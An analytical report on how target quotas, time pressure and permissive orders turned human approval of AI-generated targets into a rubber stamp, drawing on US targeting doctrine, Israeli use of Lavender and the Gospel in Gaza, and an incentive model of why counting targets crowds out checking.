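# Target quotas and time pressure as causes of rubber-stamp approval in military targeting

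## What a targeting cell approves and when approval is only nominal

Military targeting means deciding what an armed force will attack, with which weapon, and at what risk to people nearby. Modern militaries usually have a targeting cell, a team of analysts, officers and legal advisers that prepares, checks and approves targets, and they require a person to sign off each target before anyone fires. Reports from Gaza, and later from the 2026 US campaign against Iran, have raised the suspicion that some of these approvals involve very little real review. One explanation is that the institution causes this, because commanders expect a certain number of new targets, the pace of strikes leaves only moments for each file, and delay harms careers. Judging that explanation requires knowing what the person is approving and what would make the approval real.

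### One target, from proposal to strike

Procedures differ between armies. The example here uses the American one because it is unusually well documented in public. The target is invented: a walled workshop on the edge of a town, where an intelligence analyst believes a militia assembles rockets.

The student guide for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting school divides the targeting cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning, and assessment of the result. The targeting cell's work begins in target development, when an analyst opens an electronic target folder and records the building's coordinates, what it is used for, which sources support that, how old those sources are, and why destroying the building would serve the commander's objectives. The Joint Chiefs' target development standards include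 a set structure for these folders and a sample checklist.

The next step is vetting, or checking the intelligence behind a proposed target before anyone approves it. Other intelligence analysts should do this, ideally people with no stake in the proposal. They check whether it is the right building, whether the photographs are recent, and whether the two reports of rockets trace back to one informant. American doctrine separates vetting from validation, in which staff assume the intelligence is right and ask whether the commander may attack the target and still wants to. The staff also check the workshop against the no-strike list of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) treat as distinct from the target lists.

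If the workshop passes, it may go into a target bank, a list of targets the cell has researched and cleared for possible attack. It can stay there for months. In that time someone could turn the workshop into a bakery and the folder wouldn't show the change, so whoever takes a target out of the bank needs to check it again.

A military lawyer also reads the file and asks whether the workshop is a lawful military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain, and whether a different weapon or hour would reduce that harm. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. Judging whether the harm would be excessive requires a forecast of the civilian harm the planned strike would cause, so the legal review overlaps with the next step, the collateral damage estimate, which provides that forecast.

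An analyst bases that estimate on the weapon's effects, the distance to neighbouring buildings and the number of people likely to be in them. According to Defense Daily, planners compare weapons and recommend ways to lessen the damage, such as using a smaller bomb or striking at night. The course that qualifies people to make these estimates lasts five days and about 40 hours, 12 of them practical exercises, according to an August 2026 syllabus (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026). That is presumably enough to learn a standard method, but the analyst still has to find out how many families live behind the workshop, and an error in that count carries into the forecast.

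A commander with delegated authority for that kind of target decides whether to approve it. The commander should see the evidence, the doubts raised in vetting, the lawyer's advice and the estimate. Some targets need approval from a higher level, and Joint Staff training slides list a separate approval and review process for sensitive ones. After approval, planners assign an aircraft and the crew takes a last look. The crew or the commander can still call the strike off if, for example, children are playing in the yard.

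### Planned and time-sensitive targets

The workshop is a planned target. An older edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual assigns such targets to "deliberate targeting" and targets of opportunity to "dynamic targeting". Deliberate targeting is slow. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the lead time for planning air sorties at 72 hours.

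Time-sensitive targets are those that will soon vanish or soon do harm, such as a rocket launcher on the back of a truck. Their review can't take 72 hours, so a few people run the same checks in minutes, often while watching live video. Some haste therefore comes from the target itself, and reforming the institution would not remove it. The argument about quotas and time pressure is strongest when the target requires no hurry, as when a workshop will still be there next week but the reviewer gets only a minute to assess it.

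### Where software enters

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or assembles targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, such systems collect imagery, sensor data and intelligence reports, suggest likely threats and the units best placed to attack them, and write and send the orders once someone has decided. Such software could have flagged the workshop, filled in much of its folder and proposed the aircraft.

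Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The figure doesn't show how many of the other 1,980 had been checking intelligence and how many had been retyping coordinates. The distinction matters because cutting the people who retyped coordinates would not weaken review.

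In Gaza the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. Drawing on press interviews and the military's own account, *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes a process in which intelligence analysts receive the system's recommendations and pass some to a commander for the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, similarly said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI tools turned processes of hours or days into seconds. Humans can still make the final decision in a faster process, but it is unclear how much they can decide in the time that remains.

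### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets the main legal duty. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive relative to the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States never ratified the treaty and Israel never joined it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that these precautions bind every state as customary law.

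The legal standard for verification depends on the meaning of "feasible", which states commonly read as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. It sets no minimum number of minutes. A commander facing a launcher about to fire can fairly plead lack of time, but it is much less clear that a commander can plead a shortage that the campaign plan created. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, argues that the speed and scale of AI-assisted targeting can overwhelm the practical capacity to verify, and that technology which makes further precautions possible can raise the legal standard rather than lower it. A defender of high tempo (the rate at which a force proposes, approves and strikes targets) would answer that speed is itself a military consideration, since a slower campaign lets the enemy disperse. This argument has some force for mobile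 targets but rather little for a fixed target such as a workshop. Andersin concludes that militaries should ensure sufficient time to verify targets that an algorithm has generated.

### What US policy requires of human judgment

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

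The rule on human judgment requires only that the machine be designed to allow it. This does not guarantee a considered human decision before every strike, because a unit can own such a machine and still leave its people no time to judge. Another paragraph requires those who authorize or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, but the glossary does not define "judgment" or "appropriate". Jacqueline Viteznik, writing for the advocacy group ARI in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, points out that an operator could therefore comply by authorizing a recommendation after merely scanning it.

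The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The boundary is blurry, since a semi-autonomous weapon may itself cue and prioritize targets for an operator, but a program that only ranks buildings on an analyst's screen seems to fall outside the directive. An analyst in a targeting cell is not an "operator" either, because the glossary reserves that word for a person who operates a platform or weapon system. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

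The wording may not last, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no reissued text seems to have appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available. Trump's instruction was to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It doesn't mention human judgment, and a system in which approval is only nominal can still meet that requirement. A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary with questions about the rewrite. Gallego (2026) worried that it might limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment, and asked about errors in targeting recommendations from decision-support systems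 as well as about weapons.

Allied wording is about as loose. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for the United Kingdom and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO.

### A test for nominal approval

Since the official phrases don't separate a real review from an empty one, a reader needs some other way to do it. Four questions about the person who approved a target go most of the way:

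1. Did they have the evidence itself, or only a score or a summary line?
2. Did they have time to read it and to ask about it?
3. Did they have the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper?
4. Would different evidence have changed the answer?

The last question defines nominal approval, which is a sign-off that the rules require but that the approver would have given whatever the evidence showed. If the commander would have signed even if the workshop's folder had contained photographs of bread vans, the approval was nominal, whatever the commander's rank. The other questions are included because outsiders can sometimes answer them from records and interviews, while the last one concerns something that never happened. An approver who lacks evidence, time or authority can hardly respond to what is in the file, but one who has all three may still approve it regardless of what it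 contains.

Viteznik's article opens with an imagined case in which a naval officer sees a 94 percent confidence score and a recommendation to attack. She has time to read the score but not to ask what the other six percent contains, and the system logs her approval. Shoker and Dorsey say that decision-support tools in use today "only nominally preserve human control". They point to real cases, including reports that some Israeli soldiers had twenty seconds to validate a target.

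A short final review can still pass the test. If a vetting team spent three days on the workshop and was free to reject it, a commander who then reads a one-page summary in two minutes is relying on a division of labour. The test has to cover the whole chain, and it is worrying if each person in it assumes that somebody else did the checking.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that approval is nominal, because good proposals also produce one. Suppose two cells each receive 200 proposals in a month and approve 190. In the first cell, careful analysts prepare the proposals and the reviewer catches every bad one. The second cell's reviewer rejects ten for missing paperwork and ignores the evidence.

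| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 190 of 190 | 152 of 160 |
| Unsound proposals approved | 0 of 10 | 38 of 40 |
| Overall approval rate | 95% | 95% |

Let *s* be the share of proposals that are sound, *p* the chance that the cell approves a sound one and *q* the chance that it approves an unsound one. The approval rate is *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*. An outsider who knows only this rate can't work out the three values behind it. Review is useless when *q* equals *p*, as in the second cell, where both are 95 percent. To estimate *q*, someone has to find out which proposals were unsound, by investigating strikes afterwards or by slipping deliberately faulty files into the queue.

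### Three explanations for the same signature

The reviewer in the second cell might pass 38 bad files for several reasons. One is individual psychology, above all automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers have studied in experiments. Another is institutional pressure. The reviewer may face a target quota, which is a set or expected number of targets to produce in a period, or a tempo that leaves no time to read. Both are forms of production pressure, meaning any demand for output that competes with the time and care given to checking. A reviewer under such pressure may miss the flaws, or may see them and keep quiet because delay carries a penalty. A third possible reason is permissive orders. If superiors have already decided that thin evidence or many civilian deaths are acceptable, a reviewer might read every page and still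 pass files that look unsound to an outsider, because they meet the standard the reviewer was told to apply. These explanations can easily be true together, but they point to different remedies. More time per file would help a reviewer who has too little of it, might do little for one who trusts the software too much, and would do nothing for one whose orders already allow the strike.

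## Target production in Gaza, 2023–2024

The fullest public testimony about a targeting cell under production pressure comes from Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They spoke, mostly on condition of anonymity, to the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, which ran investigations in November 2023 and April 2024, and to the New York Times and the Washington Post, which each published one in December 2024. According to these accounts, the military used up its prewar target bank within days, commanders demanded new targets, software supplied them, and the people responsible for checking the software's output checked much less than before. The military's own published figures support the early parts of this account. The later parts, which matter most for the argument about quotas, rest largely on the word of a few people, and the military denies some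 of what they say.

### A target bank that ran out

*A mass assassination factory*, published in +972 Magazine, cites intelligence sources who said the Israeli air force had run out of targets of military value in earlier Gaza wars, after three weeks of bombing in 2014 and ten days in 2021, at 100 to 200 targets a day. In 2019 the military set up a target directorate, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with the help of AI. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff until January 2023, said that this "machine" generated 100 new targets a day in the May 2021 war, whereas the army had at times produced 50 a year for Gaza. Forces attacked half of those 100, according to a fuller version of the quotation in Just Security. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's effect, because it sets routine work in a slow period against an eleven-day war, when fighting exposes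 far more of the enemy.

After Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people, Israel struck Gaza at a far faster pace than in any earlier campaign there. The totals below come from +972 Magazine, which took the 2023 figure from the Israeli military's spokesperson. The daily averages are calculated from those totals.

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
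|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The directorate entered the war with several thousand targets, according to Ynet's *Seek and destroy*, an admiring report the Israeli news site published early in the ground offensive. Forces struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 540 a day. At that pace, a target bank of 4,000, for example, would last little more than a week. A New York Times investigation a year later similarly found that strikes emptied the prewar bank within days, according to Ynet's summary.

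The directorate was adding about 150 targets a day, roughly a third of the rate at which forces were striking them. Ynet also reported that the directorate had tripled its list and that forces had struck more than 12,000 targets. These figures don't fit together well, because growing the list from 4,000 to 12,000 in four weeks would take nearly 300 new targets a day. The starting list may have been larger, or different offices may have counted different things, since a missile squad detected by a sensor and a building with a researched folder may both count as a "target". Either way, the directorate could not have kept up for long by working as it had in peacetime. Military Intelligence had never rehearsed a war of this size in Gaza.

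Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, is one of the few people to discuss the shortage of targets under his own name. He told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that in conflicts with Hamas the high-value targets, which take a long time to develop, run out in the first three or four weeks. Human teams can't replace them quickly enough, he said, "and then you settle". Mimran was describing a general pattern, and he also credited AI with improving the quality of targets.

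### Software for buildings and for people

The directorate's main tool for buildings and other sites is a decision-support system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, developed it, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) traces one of the earliest public mentions to an innovation award in 2020. Its algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite footage and other data for signs of tunnels, rockets and militants' premises. An intelligence analyst is then supposed to vet each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post investigation. A former military leader said that image recognition had cut a week's work to 30 minutes. That figure refers to finding possible targets, for example by noticing a disturbed field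 where a launcher might be buried, and not to the time spent checking them.

The prewar rules for the target bank were fairly strict. Ynet's *Man replaced by machine* reports, from the same investigation, that analysts needed at least two independent sources for a finding and had to keep updating the data, and that both a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate the target.

Six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had worked with such systems told Abraham (2024) that Lavender learns the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives, then rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, lists clues a system like this can use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Sariel also complained that however many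 people an army assigns to targeting, they "cannot produce enough targets per day".

Someone has to choose the score at which a rated person becomes a target. The head of the unit's data science centre said at Tel Aviv University in 2023 that his people rank the results and determine the threshold, and that humans make the eventual decision. Once Lavender had marked a person, other programs tracked him. One of them, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the person entered his family's home, and the air force could then bomb the house.

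The army needed Lavender because commanders decided to target far more people. In earlier wars the army reserved this kind of strike for senior operatives. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of each man's rank, find out where he lived and establish when he was at home, which was feasible for a list of a few dozen. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a potential target, regardless of rank. The list grew to as many as 37,000 people, according to four of Abraham's sources. Few armies could research that many people this way during a war, so the policy caused some of the later shortage of review time, before anyone had demanded a faster pace.

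### Pressure for new targets

A source from the target directorate told +972 Magazine that staff worked quickly from a checklist, had no time to examine targets in depth, and believed that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". This belief apparently predated the war. Haaretz reported in 2019 that soldiers in the new directorate felt pressured to skip in-depth examination and that the most productive teams could earn days off. The newspaper also reported that a procedural change let the army bomb a target months after producing it without checking it again.

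The closest thing to an explicit target quota appears in a December 2024 New York Times investigation, in which five officers said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets a day. The word "encouraged" does not make clear what happened to officers who fell short.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. told him that superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". On days when too few people had a high enough rating, the officers lowered the rating required for an attack. Another source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, though nobody had given him a figure to meet. He said this made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision for someone at his level to make alone.

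The demand for targets may have started with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Israeli columnist Nahum Barnea reported in 2025 that Netanyahu had criticized the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, for striking "only" 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours. When Halevi said he did not have 5,000 targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care.

Lowering the threshold is the most direct way that a shortage of targets leads to weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people score above 80, of whom 900 are militants, and another 1,000 score between 70 and 80, of whom 600 are militants. Moving the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the supply of targets, but it also raises the number of wrongly marked people from 100 to 500. Accuracy falls from 90 percent to 75 percent, even though the software hasn't changed and no analyst has become careless. B. described a similar effect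 from experience, saying that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to bring up civil defence workers and police officers. Whether a quota reliably has this effect on what a cell approves depends on the incentives around it.

### How a sample replaced individual checks

At first the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. Officers no longer had to find out why Lavender had marked a person or look at the raw intelligence, and the sources said they had to treat its output more or less as an order.

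There is some logic to reducing the checks, since if nine in ten confirm what the software has already found, most of the checking time changes nothing. One officer who defended the practice said that a senior commander justified hours of an analyst's time but a junior militant did not, and that in war one accepts the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October. His argument has some weight because human analysts also make mistakes, and if they were wrong more than one time in ten, the software could have been an improvement. But none of Abraham's sources gives an error rate for people doing the same task, and a person checking the software's output can catch some of its mistakes without being more accurate overall.

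The sample was large enough to estimate an average. With 400 random cases and a result of 90 percent, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points either way. The problem was how the army then used that average.

The 90 percent figure applied only to the threshold and definition in force when the staff drew the sample. It no longer applied once officers lowered the threshold, because the evidence against the people they added was weaker than the evidence against the people in the sample.

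The staff who checked the sample counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, a broader category than membership of its military wing. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the staff used a similarly loose definition, they would have counted civil servants as correct identifications.

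B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a man it had marked had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else. Someone checking at a desk could correctly confirm that the registered owner belonged to Hamas, and the bomb could still kill someone else who was carrying the phone.

The most damaging consequence of dropping the checks may be that it removed the means of noticing the software's errors. Each review also tested the software, so without reviews nobody would learn if its accuracy fell from 90 percent to 80. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

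A fixed error rate does much more harm on a long list than on a short one. At ten percent, a list of 50 senior commanders would include five people by mistake, and a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700. The larger figure roughly indicates how many mistakes the army was prepared to risk, but it is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the list varied in length and the air force did not attack everyone on it. The duty to verify a target applies to each attack, so an average error rate across thousands of people does not obviously satisfy that duty for any one of them.

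The only identity check that remained for junior suspects was an officer's confirmation that the person was male. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said that hearing the person's voice was usually enough to tell. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and felt that he contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

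That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but a man marked by mistake was as likely to pass it as a real militant, so it was useless for reviewing men. Four questions distinguish nominal approval from real review, and B.'s approval of a man's identity as a target was nominal on all four. He did not have the evidence, had no time to ask for it, and had little room to refuse what he was supposed to treat as an order, and only the person's sex would have changed his answer. Strikes also depended on an examination of collateral damage, which sometimes stopped them. B. complained that when the permitted number of civilian deaths fell to five, his unit couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was at home.

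That examination had also become less thorough. In previous operations, analysts had tracked who was in a particular building. The New York Times found that officers now often relied on a simple statistical model that estimated the number of people at risk mainly from phone activity across a wide area. Abraham's sources said that the army permitted the same number of civilian deaths for each junior suspect, 15 or 20 in the first weeks, and did not weigh each case separately. Officers therefore often used averages instead of individual judgments, both about whether a man was a militant and about who would die with him.

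### The limit of 500 endangered civilians a day

Two early orders changed how much civilian harm officers could approve. The New York Times reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the high command authorized mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* repeats the figure. In most past operations, officers had approved a strike only after determining that it would harm no civilians, and limits of ten or more had been rare. A second order, at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, allowed each day's strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians in total. The command removed this daily limit two days later.

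Military sources told the newspaper that the limit had been a precaution meant to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, warned that mid-level officers could have read it as a quota of civilian deaths that they were free to reach.

The arithmetic gives some support to the military sources. If every strike had used the full allowance of 20 civilians, 25 strikes would have reached the limit of 500. Forces were hitting about 540 targets a day, so staying within the limit required forecasts averaging less than one endangered civilian per target. If applied honestly, the limit could have slowed the campaign considerably unless most of the buildings were empty. That may be why it lasted only two days, though this is a guess.

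Schmitt's warning is that once superiors have declared 500 acceptable, an officer under pressure whose running total stands at 200 in the evening has less reason to question the next file. This describes only what officers might have done. Unlike the daily numbers that the newspaper's five officers described, the limit capped harm and did not require anyone to produce targets. It was in force for two days and can hardly have shaped the habits of the whole war. The allowance of 20 civilians per strike probably had more influence, because it lasted longer and each officer could apply it without keeping a running total.

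### What the military says, and where units differed

The Israeli military rejects the central claims about Lavender. It told +972 Magazine and Local Call that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that such systems are auxiliary tools for its officers, and that an analyst must still independently examine whether a target is legitimate. It denied having a kill list. It has also called Lavender "simply a database", according to The Conversation. A military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, said that every intelligence target needs approval from both an intelligence officer and a field commander, according to the military news site Space War. The military told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

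Legal scholars outside the Israeli military have described a similarly demanding process. According to the Lieber Institute's *Israel*, an analysis published at West Point, lawyers from the Israeli military's international law department review every target that planners propose, and reservists join them when fighting begins. This is good evidence of how the system was designed to work, but much weaker evidence of what happened in October 2023.

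Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on an international law blog, calls the two accounts "at least partially consonant" because in both a human approves the software's recommendations. If the rules require two signatures and each takes 20 seconds, the military's description of its procedure is accurate, but the approval may still be nominal. The accounts conflict over whether an analyst had to examine each case independently. The military says so, while Abraham's sources say this requirement had lapsed for junior suspects. Written orders from October 2023 would settle the matter. The description of Lavender as a mere database is also hard to reconcile with the lecture in Tel Aviv, in which the head of the data science centre spoke of ranking people and choosing a threshold.

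Practice seems to have varied widely between units. The Washington Post reported that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s check, and five hours is enough for a serious inquiry. The newspaper also reported that the required number of human sources fell from two to one, and that some soldiers went ahead with none. Ynet's summary of the New York Times investigation mentions commanders who worked hard to follow the protocols, but about a dozen sources said that others had become much less strict after the shock of 7 October.

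Some reviewers did read the material and catch errors. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officers had noticed the software treating a list of high-school students sitting an exam as a list of potential militants. The mistake could have marked about 1,000 teenagers. In another case somebody noticed, apparently by chance, that a machine had mistranslated a phone call in a way that made the speaker look guilty. A check of only the target's sex would have let errors of this kind through.

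The military tightened its rules from November 2023, amid international outrage and a need to save munitions. It used fewer bombs and halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in low-priority strikes. B. said that this number had already fallen from 15 to five after the first week and then risen again. After the 7 October attack, Unit 8200 also tried to recruit more Arabic-speaking analysts, partly to evaluate its AI systems, according to three people who spoke to the Washington Post. A lower limit on civilian deaths can prevent harm without giving reviewers more time with the evidence, so the tighter rules don't by themselves show that vetting had recovered. The New York Times reports that the military confirmed changing its rules on strikes after 7 October but insisted that its methods had always been lawful.

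### How much anonymous testimony can establish

The sources had reason to withhold their names, since soldiers who disclose targeting procedures risk prosecution. The investigations also drew on different amounts of evidence. The +972 articles relied on seven sources in 2023 and six in 2024, and Yuval Abraham wrote both, so some sources may appear in each. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained internal documents. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 people, over 25 of whom had been involved in approving strikes, and reviewed dozens of military documents.

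The Guardian also published the remark about 20 seconds, and dozens of articles have repeated it since, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its accounts with the Guardian, and the wording is the same in both. B., the officer who made the remark, was estimating his own routine for one class of target in one period of the war. His estimate doesn't establish the Israeli army's standard review time, although people have cited it as that.

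His testimony still has some value as evidence. A person with a grudge usually makes himself look better than his superiors, and several of these sources did the opposite. B. defended the software while describing his own part in approving its targets. The man who added 1,200 names described his own decision, which he had come to regard as grave. Such testimony is fairly good evidence that the practices existed and that some officers felt strong pressure to produce targets.

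Thirteen or even a hundred interviews can't show how common a practice was, because the interviewees were not a random sample. The testimony also can't establish how many of the people officers approved as targets in this way would still have been approved after a longer review, which one would need to know to measure the harm done by haste. An officer who says that the army skipped a check to save time may be right about the check and only guessing about the reason, since an explicit order to skip it and a habit that nobody corrected would have looked much the same to him.

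Permissive orders are also better documented than quotas as a possible cause. The permission to endanger 20 civilians was given in an order whose date and hour are known, and the military has confirmed that its rules changed. The daily number of targets comes from what five officers remembered. This difference is to be expected, because a commander has to write down a permission for others to use it but can demand more targets verbally.

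### Lebanon and Iran in 2025 and 2026

Reporting on Israel's other campaigns includes much less testimony from inside the targeting cells. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* places Lebanon alongside Palestine and Iran in a pattern of disproportionate civilian harm, and describes the Israeli army as using AI to generate targets at unprecedented speed, but this is a general claim about the region. There seems to be no comparable testimony about daily target numbers or review times in Lebanon.

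More is known about Iran, though mainly from the military. In March 2026, during the joint campaign with the United States, a military source told Ynet (*This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*) that the number of Iranian targets had grown by hundreds of percent since the twelve-day war of June 2025, and that Military Intelligence had been working "in emergency mode" ever since. Hundreds of people worked in teams, each responsible for one category, such as missile stockpiles or senior commanders. When fighting began, the organization switched to a wartime format called the Target Center, which updates targets during the campaign, sometimes shortly before a strike.

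The early part of that campaign looks different from October 2023. The teams had spent months building the target list, and by the second week the military had struck only dozens of targets that it had not defined beforehand. In Gaza, the directorate had needed about 150 new targets every day. A list that large should ease some of the pressure on the people who check targets during the fighting. It also gives them many old target folders to recheck, since the same source said the country's government had been moving headquarters, missiles and senior officials. The source presented the growth of the list as an achievement and gave no figure for how many proposed targets the teams had examined and rejected.

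## How target quotas change what gets approved

A targeting cell can count the targets it adds to its bank more easily than the mistakes it avoids. When an analyst works out that a rocket workshop has become a bakery, nothing happens and nobody outside the cell hears about it. A commander who rewards the number of targets added is therefore rewarding only part of the work. Economists have analysed this problem mostly in factories, schools and central banks, but their reasoning applies fairly well to targeting. The military cases are less clear-cut, and one of the best known, the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, supports the argument about quotas less directly than it first appears to.

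### Why a count draws effort away from checking

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but "Goodhart's law" now covers any measure that loses its meaning when somebody attaches rewards to it. The number of targets a cell produces is likely to be such a measure. It is a reasonable sign of how well the cell understands the enemy until careers depend on it. An officer can then raise the number without learning anything new, by listing one compound as four separate buildings or by approving files that need another day's work.

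Goodhart's law concerns the measure. What happens to the rest of the job is the subject of a model by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer wants a worker to do several things and can measure some of them better than others. In a simple version there are two tasks. The employer measures the first with some random error and can't measure the second at all. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus, α, for each measured unit of the first task. The bonus that serves the employer best is

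α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The denominator accounts for risk, so the bonus should be smaller if the measure is noisy (a large *σ*²) or if the worker dislikes uncertain pay (a large *r*). The *C* terms describe how quickly effort becomes a burden to the worker. The important one here is *C*₁₂, which is positive when effort on the first task makes effort on the second more of a burden, as it does when both have to fit into the same eight hours.

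In that case, the bonus gets more of the measured task done, partly at the expense of the unmeasured one. The best bonus shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, and it can fall to zero. This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom can explain why some employers pay a flat wage even though they have good, objective measures of output and their workers respond strongly to bonuses.

In a targeting cell, producing targets is the measured task and checking them is the unmeasured one. The formula assumes that workers do some of the unmeasured task without any reward, which seems right for most analysts, who presumably don't want to bomb civilians. The bonus for producing targets does harm by drawing analysts away from checking they would otherwise have done.

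The result reverses if the two tasks help each other, so that *C*₁₂ is negative. An analyst who carefully maps a whole rocket network may end up with more targets and better evidence for each, so rewarding the count would also encourage careful work. This is more plausible in peacetime, when a team has months, than in a week when the target bank is empty.

Armies reward officers with praise and promotion rather than paying them per target. Before the war, teams in Israel's target directorate could reportedly earn days off as well. The model only requires that the officer values the reward.

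### A worked example

Suppose an officer earns one unit of credit for each target. A target has a 10 percent chance of being wrong if the officer doesn't check its file, and every ten minutes of checking halves that chance. The shortest check takes one minute. Each error brings the officer an expected penalty of *P* units. These numbers are invented, and the halving is a simplification.

An officer who spends *t* minutes on each target has an error chance of 0.1 × 2^(−*t*/10) and earns, per minute,

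(1 − *P* × error chance) ÷ *t*

With *P* = 5, the officer gains about 0.53 units a minute from one-minute checks and 0.075 from ten-minute checks, so the officer does best by rushing. With *P* = 20, the officer loses 0.87 units a minute on one-minute checks and does best with checks of about 24 minutes.

| Expected penalty per error | Best check | Targets per hour | Error chance | Errors per 100 hours |
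|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 minute | 60 | 9.3% | 560 |
| 11 | 7 minutes | 8.3 | 6.0% | 50 |
| 20 | 24 minutes | 2.5 | 1.9% | 4.6 |

The switch comes just above *P* = 10 because an unchecked target earns one unit of credit and loses, on average, a tenth of *P*. The officer therefore gains by handling as many files as possible until *P* passes 10, when unchecked files start to lose credit on average and the officer has to check to come out ahead.

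Someone who audited only the error rate would miss most of the harm. From the bottom row to the top row, the error chance rises fivefold, but the number of errors (last column) rises about 120-fold because the officer also processes 24 times as many targets.

*P* is an expected penalty, so it depends on how likely the error is to be discovered. If investigators trace one error in twenty back to the officer who made it, the penalty for a discovered error has to exceed 200 units, or the credit for 200 targets, before careful checking is in the officer's interest. After many strikes, nobody investigates, and *P* may then consist of little except the officer's own conscience. An officer who would feel severe guilt over killing a family has a high *P* even in an army that punishes nobody.

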